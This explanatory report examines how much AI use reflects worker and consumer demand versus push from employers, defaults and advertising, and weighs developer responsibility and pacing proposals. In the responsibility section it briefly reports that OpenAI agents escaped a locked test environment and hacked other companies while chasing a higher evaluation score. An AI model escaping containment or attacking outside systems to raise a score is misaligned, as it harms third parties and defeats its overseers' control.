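Some surveys suggest that workers are refusing AI on a large scale. The headline of *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) states that 80% "outright refuse" adoption mandates. The figure comes from a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries by WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP. WalkMe sells tools for getting employees to use software, so it benefits if employers think they have an adoption problem.

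The headline also combines two survey answers, neither of which shows that a worker refused an instruction. In the past 30 days, 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools and done the work by hand. That group could include someone who uses AI every day but wrote one difficult email herself. Another 33% had not used AI at all, and WalkMe's own report says that these people have not been reached, rather than that they are resisting AI.

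Surveys that report large benefits need the same caution. Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on AI, surveyed nearly 12,000 frontline employees, and 42% said regular AI use saved them eight hours a week. Workers can easily misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI. Those whose bosses favor AI may also exaggerate the time it saves, just as they may exaggerate how much they use it.

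### Use without permission

Workers who use AI without their employer's approval provide some of the best evidence of user demand, because nobody at work rewards them for it and they may get into trouble if a manager finds out. Workers who also pay for their own accounts provide even stronger evidence, although card payment records don't show whether a subscription is for work.

It is hard to say how common unapproved use is. Lichtenberg cites an MIT study which found that employees at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, often without approval, while only 40% of the companies had official subscriptions. The 90% refers to companies, so a firm with 10,000 employees could count even if only a handful of them used personal accounts. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) describes the study's sources as more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects,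 interviews at 52 organizations, and surveys of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. This is enough evidence to show that unapproved use exists in many firms, but not to estimate how many workers do it.

A much larger Danish survey gives a better estimate of AI use without an employer's push. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports on a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. It covered 11 occupations chosen because chatbots could plausibly help in them, including accounting, teaching and software development. Among workers whose employers neither encouraged AI use nor provided a chatbot or training, 41% had used a chatbot for work, and 7% did so daily.

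Employers can also hold use below what workers want. In an earlier survey of 100,000 Danish workers, *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) found that workers saw great potential in ChatGPT, but employers' restrictions and a need for training often held them back. When Humlum and Vestergaard told some workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save, those workers raised their own estimates but did not become more likely to adopt it, according to Chicago Booth, Humlum's business school. When an employer forbids a useful tool, the number of users understates demand, and removing the ban would raise use without any push.

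### What encouragement adds

Humlum and Vestergaard's later survey also shows how AI use varies among workers of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation, depending on what their employers do.

| What the employer does | Have used a chatbot at work | Use one daily |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 7% |
| Encourages use | 76% | 18% |
| Encourages use, and provides a chatbot and training | 93% | 28% |

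If employers caused the whole difference, they would account for 56% of the people who have tried a chatbot in the most active workplaces ((93 − 41) ÷ 93) and 75% of the daily users. Daily use depends more on the employer here than trying a chatbot does, even though daily use is normally better evidence of demand.

These percentages probably overstate push. An employer may encourage AI because the staff already use it, and training can increase a worker's own demand by making the tool more useful to her. Workers also learn from encouragement that they are allowed to use AI. The neutral baseline for judging a mandate is a workplace that permits AI without rewarding or penalizing its use, but the workplaces that do nothing include some where AI is forbidden or nobody knows the rules. More than 41% of their workers might use it if they had clear permission.

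Humlum and Vestergaard call the comparison descriptive, but the results held after they controlled for the firm's age, size and productivity, and for the tasks each worker did. Firms' observable characteristics explained only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within occupations, so similar firms often had quite different policies.

Users in workplaces that encouraged AI also reported larger benefits. If encouragement had only drawn in reluctant people with little use for chatbots, the average benefit per user should have fallen. Encouragement may help people find better uses, or these workplaces may have more work that suits AI. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, Humlum and Vestergaard found no sign of these benefits in workers' pay. They could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%, even though many users reported saving time.

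Makridis found a similar pattern in Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 American employees from 2023 to early 2026. Workers who said their organization had communicated a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI at least a few times a week, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24 to 29 points. This estimate compares different people at the same time. Frequent users may be more likely to notice or remember a strategy, which would explain part of the gap.

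Makridis also followed the same people over time, including some who changed employers, but used those comparisons to study well-being rather than adoption. Among people who changed jobs, frequent AI use without a clear strategy was associated with noticeably more burnout, and a clear strategy offset most of the difference. In the full sample, the offset largely disappeared when Makridis compared each worker only with their own responses at other times. The evidence that a clear strategy protects frequent users from burnout is therefore suggestive at best.

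Employer encouragement may also help explain differences between countries. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 26 to 36% in six European countries. The St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026) estimates that differences in who works where account for about 55% of the gap on average. Adding employer encouragement raises the share explained to more than 95% in five of the six countries. But the calculation only shows that encouragement and use occur together. If American jobs suit AI better in ways the survey missed, American employers would encourage AI more and their workers would use it more, even if encouragement had no effect on use.

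The Copilot experiment removes one of these doubts, because every worker with a licence had the same tool. Average use still ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. The firm a worker belonged to explained about 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for the worker's earlier habits with email, documents and meetings. The workplace evidently matters a great deal, but firms did not choose their training or management at random, so the experiment can't show which features of the workplace made the difference.

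### A test that an employer could run

An employer could separate these causes by randomizing which teams it encourages to use AI. It would give all its staff the same assistant and clear permission to use it, then choose half of its teams at random for three months of training and reminders. Choosing whole teams works better than choosing individuals because colleagues share tips and copy one another. After three months, the employer would stop the encouragement and keep measuring use.

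With invented numbers, the share of people using the assistant each week might look like this:

| | Before | During encouragement | Three months after it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged teams | 30% | 60% | 47% |
| Other teams | 30% | 36% | 40% |

During the encouragement, push accounts for 24 of the 60 percentage points, or 40%. Three months later, a difference of 7 points remains. The people who make up this difference would not be using the assistant if they had never been encouraged, but they now use it without further encouragement. The encouragement probably helped them discover a tool they like, as two weeks with Bing did for some Google users. If the difference had fallen to zero, the encouragement would have produced only temporary compliance.

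The employer also has to keep usage out of appraisals, and Amazon's experience suggests that a promise isn't enough. Giving individual records only to the researchers would be safer, because managers couldn't check them. The researchers should read a sample of queries to look for padding. They should also survey workers anonymously about personal accounts, because a worker who switches from her own chatbot to the company's is not a new AI user.

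The test needs many teams. The formula for advertising experiments implies that detecting a lasting difference of 7 points would take about 770 people per group if they all behaved independently. People in the same team don't behave independently, so the groups must be larger. If teams have ten members and a tenth of the variation in use is between teams, each group needs 1.9 times as many people, which is about 1,460 people or 146 teams. A smaller firm could still detect a difference as large as the one seen during the encouragement.

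To find out whether AI improves output, the employer could randomize access instead. The average effect of access will understate the effect of use, because many people with access rarely use the tool. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which customer-service agents with access to an assistant used it in only about 21.5% of chats. If access changes output only through use, researchers can correct for this by dividing the effect of access by the difference in use between people with and without access. In the Copilot experiment, access saved an average of 1.3 hours a week on email, and the corrected estimate was 3.6 hours for people who became regular users because they received a licence.

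The larger figure, 3.6 hours saved, applies only to people who become regular users when they are free to choose. Those who ignore the tool may have good reasons, so the employer can't assume that forcing them to use it would save them as much time.

An employer that already has a target can run the test in reverse by removing it in randomly chosen branches. The medical-device company came close to doing this, but even its lower target required 100 queries a month, so its records can't show how many employees would have kept using the assistant without a target.

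## Combining the evidence into one estimate

No experiment or survey covers all five push channels, so a researcher who wants a single push share has to build it from partial evidence. The researcher should first state the decision that the estimate will serve, then choose an outcome, name the counterfactual, pick a design, run checks and report a range, in that order.

### From a decision to a question

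Suppose a phone maker sells phones with an AI assistant already switched on. A regulator wants to know what would happen if new owners had to pick "on" or "off" during setup. An investor wants to know how many users the assistant would keep if its supplier lost the deal with the phone maker. Both might ask how much of the use is push, but they need different numbers, because the assistant would still be one tap away after the regulator's change and would be gone from the phone if the deal ended.

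The choice of outcome can change the answer just as much. PPC Land's *AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8% in first randomized study* describes an experiment with 1,065 desktop Chrome users. When Google's AI-written answers appeared, people clicked 39.8% fewer ordinary links to other sites, and searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5%. Their ratings of the search experience did not measurably improve. The effect is therefore large for a publisher but roughly zero for someone who cares only about user satisfaction.

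The step people most often skip is naming the counterfactual. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a primer, treats a causal question as meaningful only once the researcher specifies the intervention, the population, the comparison and the outcome. Epidemiologists have argued about this for years because they use a measure built like the push share, called the "attributable fraction". It is the overall risk of a disease minus the risk among people without some exposure, all divided by the overall risk.

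Levine (2006) argues in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* that we can learn little about prevention from such a fraction unless we can name an intervention that would produce the change. In the case of deaths "due to obesity", for example, persuading people to eat better and exercise would affect mortality very differently from giving them all liposuction, although both would reduce obesity. Similarly, "use without the default" could mean use when owners choose during setup, when the assistant starts switched off in a settings menu, or when owners have to download it.

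Levine also points out that defining the exposure more broadly produces a larger fraction. If being over 15 counts as a risk factor for breast cancer, it accounts for essentially every case, but this doesn't help explain what causes the disease. Likewise, a researcher who counts merely offering the assistant as push will find that push accounts for 100% of its use.

### Picking a design and checking it

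Most kinds of evidence identify one part of the answer fairly well and leave another part open.

| Evidence | What it can identify | What it cannot identify |
|---|---|---|
| User counts and adoption curves | How many people use the tool | Why they use it |
| Surveys of what people would accept to go without AI | Roughly how much access is worth to them | Whether they would have started without a push |
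| Payment by the user | That the tool is worth the price to her | Its value to people who use a free version |
| Opt-out rates | That those who opted out did not want it | What everyone else prefers |
| Active choice | Demand, given what people know now | Value they would discover by using the tool |
| A trial, then active choice | Demand after some experience | Whether people learned something or formed a habit |
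| A randomly changed default | The effect of that default | The effect of the other push channels |
| Rollouts, bans and outages | The effect of one event, often by difference in differences | The separate effect of anything else that happened then |
| Withheld advertisements | What the advertisements add | Whether they informed or persuaded |
| Randomly encouraged teams | Use that encouragement adds, and how much lasts | Whether the tool improves output |

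Every row has a gap, so it helps to combine rows whose gaps differ. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) recommends combining methods whose main biases are unrelated, and finds agreement most convincing when those biases would push the results in opposite directions. For example, a survey of keen volunteers probably overstates demand for an assistant, while an active choice among people who have never tried it probably understates demand. If the survey suggests that 30% of owners want the assistant and the active choice suggests 18%, the true figure probably lies between them, provided that neither method has another serious bias.

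*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing the methods before seeing any results. Otherwise researchers can keep adding methods until several happen to agree. Researchers can also check an outcome that the default setting should not affect, such as how many photographs people take. If people whose assistant was on by default take far more photographs than people whose assistant was off by default, the two groups probably differed from the start.

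### An invented assistant

This example uses invented numbers but follows the design of the search experiment. A company randomly assigns 6,000 new phone owners to three equal groups and counts weekly users three months later.

| Group | Use the assistant weekly |
|---|---|
| Assistant switched on from the start | 40% |
| Active choice during setup | 18% |
| Two-week trial, then active choice | 26% |

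Of the 40 points, 18 come from prior demand, meaning people who would pick the assistant before trying it. Another 8 come from people who learn its value through exposure. The last 14 come from people who keep the assistant only because they do nothing about it.

The default accounts for 22 of the 40 points (55%) if the 8 points count as push, and 14 (35%) if they count as pull, so how they are counted determines whether most of the use is push or pull. Which figure to use depends on the question, and better data would not settle it. A regulator estimating the effect of a choice screen on new phones should use 55%, because new owners will not have tried the assistant. A regulator who plans to show the screen to people who have already used the assistant for a while should use 35%.

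The choice of definition affects the estimate more than sampling error does. With 2,000 people per group, the 95% confidence interval is about 50 to 60% for the higher figure and about 29 to 41% for the lower one. An accurate report would give the default's share of weekly use as 35 to 55%, compared with an active choice between "on" and "off", and explain that the answer depends on how one treats value learned through exposure. Averaging the two figures to get 45% would answer neither regulator's question.

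The three-way split also depends on the assumption that the 18% are part of the 26%, and the 26% part of the 40%, which we can't test from the group averages. A trial can put people off. If people making up 3 of the 18 points would have dropped the assistant after two weeks, and new users making up 11 points came to like it, the net gain would still be 8 points. Owning a phone with an assistant on it is also not the same as trying the assistant. If 4 of the 26 points are people who would never have noticed it without the organized trial, inaction accounts for 18 of the original 40 points rather than 14.

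Some of the 8 points may be due to habit, a possibility the search experiment also left open. The company could learn more by adding a group that has the trial, goes a month without the assistant, and then chooses. Habit should weaken over that month, while people who had learned what the assistant could do should mostly remember.

### Two causes at once

All three groups saw the company's advertising, so the 18 points of prior demand may include some push. Suppose the company runs the test again and also varies whether owners see advertising. Owners who see no advertising get a plain description of the assistant, and owners without the default make an active choice.

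| | No advertising | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
| No default | 10% | 18% |
| Assistant on by default | 22% | 40% |

Only 10% would use the assistant without either kind of push. Together, the two account for 30 of the 40 percentage points, or 75%, compared with 55% for the default alone.

The 30 points are harder to divide between the two channels. The default adds 12 points without advertising (22 − 10) and 22 points with it (40 − 18). Advertising adds 8 points without the default and 18 with it. Together they add 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects (12 + 8), presumably because some people use the assistant only if they have heard of it and find it already switched on.

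A common way to divide the total is to remove the causes one at a time and record what each removal costs.

| Order of removal | Points for the default | Points for advertising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default first, then advertising | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Advertising first, then default | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Average of both orders | 17 | 13 | 30 |

Both orders account for all 30 points, as any order would. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) makes the same observation about financial forecasts, where analysts want to know which inputs changed a forecast. Whichever cause goes first gets all of the extra 10 points.

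The average in the last row is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, give the general formula, which for a cause j is

Cⱼ = Σ [k!(n − k − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(s + j) − f(s)]

Here n is the number of causes, s is any set of the other causes, k is the number of causes in s, and f(s) is the level of use when only the causes in s are present. The sum covers every possible s. With two causes, both weights are ½, so the default gets ½ × 12 + ½ × 22 = 17. This splits the extra 10 points equally between the two causes.

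Audoly and colleagues note that only this method satisfies four conditions together: the contributions add up to the total, the order in which causes are removed makes no difference, a cause that never changes anything gets zero, and contributions to a sum of outcomes equal the sums of the contributions to each outcome. These are sensible rules for dividing a total, but they do not show that the default caused 17 points, since no group in the experiment gained or lost 17 points when the default changed.

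The order can matter a great deal. In the search market that Allcott and colleagues simulated, inertia contributes −0.2 points to Google's share if it is counted first, and 3.9 points if users' misperceptions of Bing are counted first. The average, 1.85 points, hides this change in sign.

All five push channels could be ordered in 120 ways and combined in 32, so a full experiment would need 32 groups. For models with many causes, *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* recommends averaging over at least 1,000 randomly chosen orders. This saves computing time, but the researcher still needs a believable estimate of use under each combination, and few companies would run enough tests to provide these estimates.

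### Why the data favor no order

The four percentages in the invented experiment are the results under each combination of default and advertising. They can't be used to decide which cause to count first. Researchers have proposed rules for choosing, such as starting with the largest cause. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* gives an example in which smoking accounts for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and dust at work together account for 51.2%. If smoking is counted first, dust gets the remaining 10.0%. If some of the coughing needed both causes, dust would get a larger share when counted first.

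The paper favors ordering causes by how one leads to another. This makes sense when there is a chain, for instance if an assistant that is on by default then sends the user promotional messages. But the researcher needs separate evidence of the chain. Knowing which push came first doesn't help. Even if a company advertised for a year before it preinstalled the assistant, the default would still add only 12 points if the advertising stopped.

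The decision being made often determines which estimate to use. A regulator who can ban the default but not the advertising should expect use to fall by 22 points. A company that has already cancelled its advertising and is considering dropping the default too should expect a fall of 12 points. The Shapley value predicts neither result. It is more useful for dividing a total, such as a bonus shared between the team that negotiated the preinstallation and the team that ran the advertisements.

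Some scientists reject such divisions altogether. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that when causes interact, nobody can meaningfully assign each one a quantity. He gave the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. But if one man only makes mortar for the other to use, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick in the wall can't tell us how much each man contributed.

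The invented assistant falls between these cases. The default alone adds 12 points of users and advertising alone adds 8, so these contributions can be counted separately, like the bricks laid by two bricklayers. Lewontin's objection applies fully to the other 10 points, which appear only when both are present. A researcher can therefore report 12, 8 and a joint 10, and divide the joint part only if someone needs it divided.

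The problem is clearest when every cause is necessary. *The causal pie model* borrows an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in which a lamp needs a bulb, wiring, a switch that is on, a power grid and a power source. Removing any one of them puts out the light, so each is 100% responsible and the total is 500%. A reader who sees a headline that the default causes 55% of an assistant's use therefore can't infer how much of that use advertising causes. In the invented experiment, advertising causes 45% (18 ÷ 40). The two shares happen to add up to 100%, even though a quarter of the use would occur without either cause.

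*Unraveling Causality* distinguishes "why does it happen?", which looks for the various causes of an outcome, from "what if?", which compares the outcome with an alternative. "What share is push?" is a "what if?" question, though it can sound like a question about why people use the assistant, so any estimate needs a stated baseline. If the baseline in the invented test were an assistant hidden in a settings menu, perhaps 4% would use it without advertising, and the share due to both channels would rise from 75% to 90% without any change in what people want.

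### Common errors and their direction

Treating opt-out rates as a measure of preference understates supplier push. If 5% of owners turn the assistant off, the other 95% do not necessarily want it. *Imposing AI* (2025), a study of how apps present AI features, found that turning a feature off often took extra effort, even where it was possible. One AI feature on Google Play could not be turned off permanently, and the sports app Strava introduced AI comments with no way to turn them off.

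Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what a researcher can learn by observing choices under both defaults. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. If the company assigns the defaults at random and no one picks an option just to defy the default, 40% would agree under either rule, 35% would refuse under either, and 25% follow the default. Among the 75% whose choice doesn't depend on the default, 53% prefer to share. Among all customers, the share who prefer to share could be from 40% to 65%, because the choices of the other 25% don't show which option they prefer.

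Measuring over a short period usually overstates the effect of supplier push, because people without the default may find the tool later and people with it may eventually turn it off. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American firms that began automatically enrolling new employees in a retirement plan, raising their contributions, or both. Extrapolating from the first year, as early research did, suggested that these policies raised saving by 2.6% of income, but the full estimate was 0.6%.

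Part of that drop came from employees who changed jobs and withdrew their savings, and AI adoption has no close equivalent to this. But employees without the defaults also raised their own contributions over time and closed much of the gap. In a larger sample of firms, 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Novelty can instead make a short study understate push, because someone who picks "on" out of curiosity may lose interest within a month.

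An average effect can hide large differences between groups, and ignoring them can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose the default adds 4 points among owners who already use a chatbot and 40 among those who have never tried one. If the groups are equally large, the average is 22, but an online survey panel made up of 80% chatbot users would give about 11, half the true effect. Extrapolating from people who choose deliberately to those who keep the default is also risky. In their pension data, Goldin and Reck found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer being enrolled. If people who passively keep an assistant are similar, counting them all as unwilling users overstates push. But they may equally find it a nuisance and have never opened the settings.

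The last error is treating one product's default effect as evidence about demand for AI in general. This overstates how much the default pushes people into using AI. If 15 of the 22 points in the invented test came from people who switched from another chatbot, the default created only 7 points of new AI use. Similarly, people who choose "off" may be happy with a rival product, so their choice is poor evidence that they don't want AI.

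The amount of switching varies from product to product, so researchers can't correct for it by reducing every product's figure by the same percentage. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) compared the use of AI models in apps before and after new releases. A new version of Claude seemed mainly to replace the previous one, while use of Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without any obvious fall in the use of other models.

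## Developer responsibility and the claim that users chose it

AI companies sometimes defend their products by saying that people choose to use them, and critics reply that people had little choice. Both sides are making claims about the push share, but they rarely put a number on it.

### Two arguments about demand

The argument from user choice assumes that adults usually know better than a company or a regulator what helps them. If millions of people keep using AI when they could stop, it is presumably doing them some good. On this view, a developer that refuses to meet this demand overrides their judgment and denies them a benefit.

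OpenAI has come close to making this argument outright. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) argues for letting adults use AI "on their own terms", within wide limits that society sets, and predicts that access will become a utility on par with electricity or clean water. When critics objected to the company's plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports. But Altman doesn't treat use as proof of benefit. In *Sora update #1*, he promised to change or discontinue OpenAI's video app if most users did not feel after six months that it had improved their lives.

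The claim that restraint denies people a benefit is strongest in medicine, where people die when cures are delayed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. But this argument is about what the technology can do rather than what users choose, since a cure would also help people who had never used a chatbot.

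On the other side, Brennan of the AI Now Institute said in 2026 that AI companies' huge spending has led to a "deliberate push for AI everywhere — no matter whether the demand is there". Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, argues in *Down with AI doom* (2026) that talk of inevitable change hides human decisions, and that people are frustrated at having no say in them.

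Brennan's statement explains why companies push, but it can't show that people don't want the product. A company with that much money at stake would promote an unpopular product as hard as a popular one. A news item on the institute's own website, *AI is costing jobs but not always the way you think*, summarizes the view of Brennan's colleague Sarah Myers West as "Demand for AI is strong". Both statements can be true. The argument from user choice has the opposite weakness, because it counts everyone who uses AI as having chosen it.

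### Galbraith and Hayek on created wants

Economists had a version of this dispute more than sixty years ago. In *Consumer Behavior and the Dependence Effect*, an extract from his book *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) disputed the usual case for increasing production, which is that people want more. He argued that production itself creates many of those wants, and that "one cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants." He compared economists who ignored this to a man who raises money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full. Production can create wants passively, when people see what their neighbors have, or actively, through advertising, on which companies spent about $10 billion in 1956.

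In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Friedrich Hayek (1961) agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, but denied that this makes those wants unimportant. He pointed out that nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, and argued that a taste for Jane Austen is no less worth satisfying because a teacher instilled it. He also denied that any one producer can determine what people want, because each competes with all the others and with the example set by the consumer's friends. He conceded that if a producer could do so, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

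The search experiment is good evidence for Hayek. A third of the Google users who were paid to try Bing kept it afterward, when they were free to choose. They would not have wanted Bing if the researchers had left them alone, but most of them said it was better than they had expected. This hardly counts as creating a want, since they had always wanted good search results and had only learned of another way to get them. Galbraith wrote that a hungry man need never be told of his need for food, but people may still need to be told about a product that meets a need they already have.

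Hayek could also cite Copilot as evidence that even a company as well placed as Microsoft can't determine what its customers want. Microsoft promoted Copilot heavily for almost three years, but employers had still bought it for fewer than 7% of business seats.

The best evidence for Galbraith's view is about imitation. Parents would pay more for their child's AI subscription when more of the other teenagers in their state used AI, and some of those who let their child use it also wanted a ban. Most TikTok users in the student experiment would have paid for everyone to lose it. Hayek thought people exaggerated the importance of keeping up with the Joneses, and argued that such spending doesn't show that people have run out of important needs. That answers Galbraith's claim about total production, but it doesn't defend the argument from user choice, because a student who would pay for everyone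 to lose a product isn't better off because it exists, even if she uses it every day.

*From Galbraith to Economic Freedom*, a free-market critique from the Institute of Economic Affairs, objects that no scientific study has validated Galbraith's analysis. The TikTok result now supports one part of that analysis, but the same experiment found no such trap for map apps, so the result may not apply to AI.

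Neither economist deals with people who use a product without wanting it at all. Among those who stayed with Bing after the researchers changed their default, 42% had forgotten to change back or couldn't be bothered. They had not acquired a taste for Bing, as Hayek's reader does for novels, and no advertisement had persuaded them. Hayek relied on each consumer having "the choice between all those different offers", which is little help if she never considers the choice. An employee who sends pointless queries to meet a target is also using a product without wanting it.

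In the invented test of a phone assistant, 18 of the 40 points of weekly use came from people who would have chosen it anyway, 8 from people who came to value it by using it, and 14 from people who left the setting alone. Hayek gives a good reason to count the 8 points with the 18, so a developer could fairly say that 26 of the 40 points reflect what users want, but could not say this of the other 14. However, the people who came to value the assistant approved of it only after the company had made the choice for them and for everyone who turned out not to like it.

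### Where the split matters

A person who looks at the options and turns an assistant on accepts the risks she knows about, such as losing an afternoon to a wrong answer. If the assistant came with an update and she never noticed the setting, she hasn't accepted those risks. Demand pull is therefore necessary but not sufficient for moral consent (courts have their own tests). Most of the users Cao and colleagues interviewed chose a tool mainly because it was popular, and many of those took popularity as a sign of security, so they may not have known what risks they were accepting.

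Whether adoption comes from demand or push also affects how much credit a company deserves for the good its product does. Suppose an accountant gets $50 of value a month from ChatGPT and would get $45 from a rival if ChatGPT closed. OpenAI has added $5. Now suppose a travel app puts an assistant in front of a retired man who would never have looked for one, and it saves him $20 worth of trouble a month. The app has added the full $20. A company can therefore deserve more credit for helping people discover something useful than for meeting demand that others would have met. But the push also makes the company more responsible for whatever goes wrong, because the man would not have run the risk without it.

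Whether users chose a product has little bearing on a developer's responsibility for harm to people who never used it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, so whether ChatGPT's users chose it freely makes no difference to the two companies. Devlin lists other people who are affected by AI without choosing it, including those who mine the raw materials, moderate the output or live near data centers. In a post quoted by Futurism, Altman accepts a limit on user freedom, writing that OpenAI will "still not allow things that cause harm to others".

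Why people use an assistant does affect how easily a company could reduce such harm. If every weekly user of the invented assistant causes the same small harm to strangers, the 14 points of inactive users cause 35% of the total. The company could remove that part without taking away anything its users had chosen or come to value. To reduce the rest, it would have to make the assistant safer or take it away from people who want it.

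### If a rival would supply it anyway

Developers can also make the replaceability argument, which is that holding back would achieve nothing because someone else would supply the same thing. Anthropic makes a stronger version in a statement quoted by Lawfare, arguing that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the field to developers who care less about safety.

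The argument depends on three quantities. Let r be the share of a company's users who would move to a rival if it withdrew its product. Let h be the harm its product does per user, and k the harm per user of the rival's product. Withdrawing reduces total harm only if

h > r × k

If 80% of users would switch to a rival product that is equally harmful, withdrawing prevents a fifth of the harm. If the rival is 25% more harmful, withdrawing prevents none of it, and if the rival is worse than that, withdrawing increases the total harm. But if only 30% of users would switch, the rival would have to be more than three times as harmful for staying in the market to be the better choice.

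Strong demand pull makes r large. People who went looking for ChatGPT in its first year would probably look for another chatbot if it closed, and the card data suggest that customers care much less about the provider than about having AI. The replaceability argument is therefore fairly good for a popular chatbot that people seek out. It also reduces the company's credit for the benefits, because a rival would have delivered most of them. Amodei writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". These outcomes are alternatives, because the first assumes that nobody else builds it and the second assumes that somebody does.

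r is small when only one platform can exert the push, even if rivals could supply an assistant. Meta decides which assistants appear in WhatsApp, and it tried to keep the others out. If it had not added its own, no rival could have put one in the same place without Meta's permission, and most people who use Meta AI only because they noticed it there would not have used an assistant. Only Microsoft could move its household subscribers to a plan with Copilot. Phone defaults are easier to replace, because a phone maker that drops one assistant can install another.

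A company's presence may also change what its rivals do. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field", although he thinks Anthropic's example makes other companies safer. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's approach encourages others to race toward superintelligence and to copy safety practices that are still badly inadequate. Any such acceleration belongs in h, as part of the harm of staying, and makes the replaceability argument harder to defend.

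People seem to consider how replaceable someone was when they assign blame. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, developed a model that estimates how likely an outcome would have been to change with someone else in a person's place. It predicts that people will hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. But this way of judging can be a poor guide when several companies do the same thing. If each of four labs is excused because the other three would have done the same, none of them is responsible for what all four did. The invented office had the same structure, since removing either the default or the tracking lost few users, but removing both lost more than half.

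### Pacing development and pacing adoption

That is also why most proposals to slow AI down require the labs to act together. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (count from Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They say no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", which Axios compares to a prisoner's dilemma.

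Amodei proposed three steps in September: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, the only one that does not depend on rivals. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws call on the labs to agree on a pacing framework immediately. Others doubt that the industry should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and argues that regulation can change the incentives driving that race.

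These proposals concern how fast companies improve their models, and adoption can keep growing while development slows. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run of that training on hold. It adds that customer-facing products are not paused. The same newsletter announces that ads in ChatGPT will expand into 31 more European markets, to help pay for free access.

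Slower adoption could still slow development by reducing revenue. OpenAI describes a "flywheel" in which broad access brings in revenue, which pays for the computing power to build better models. Limits on consumer defaults would affect only part of that revenue, because businesses already provide more than half of it. Slower adoption would also serve another aim of pacing, which is to give society time to "harden around" new capabilities, as Altman put it.

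A limit slows adoption less when more of the lost users move to rivals. If a supplier loses L users and a share r of them move to rivals, total AI use falls by L × (1 − r). In the invented test, an active choice that reduced the assistant's use by 22 points would cut total AI use by only 7 points if the users who made up the other 15 went back to another chatbot. Total use might not fall at all if the rule applied to only one supplier and the phone maker switched on a rival's assistant instead. Something similar happened in Turkey when Huawei made Yandex the default search engine on its phones.

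| Limit | When it would slow AI adoption | When it would mostly move users |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice for built-in assistants | It covers every supplier, and many users have no other assistant | It covers one supplier, and another takes over the default |
| Less advertising | All suppliers cut back, and many people don't yet know what AI can do for them | One supplier cuts back, and the others keep advertising |
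| No free subscriptions | Rivals stop giving them away too | Good free versions remain |
| No usage targets at work | Staff used AI only to meet the target | Staff prefer their own accounts |
| Opening a platform to rivals | Rarely, because it adds options | Usually |

Ending targets at work may be the least harmful way to reduce AI use. When the Chinese medical-device company lowered its target, nearly all the queries that disappeared were repeated or off-task. Limits on defaults harm users more, because some people would never discover a tool they would have liked. In the invented test, an active choice during setup would lose the 8 points of users in that group as well as the 14 points of inactive users. A two-week trial before the choice would lose only the 14. A regulator who wants to end unwanted use should therefore prefer the trial. One who wants slower adoption for its own sake might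 prefer the choice during setup, but would have to justify depriving people of a tool that would have benefited them.

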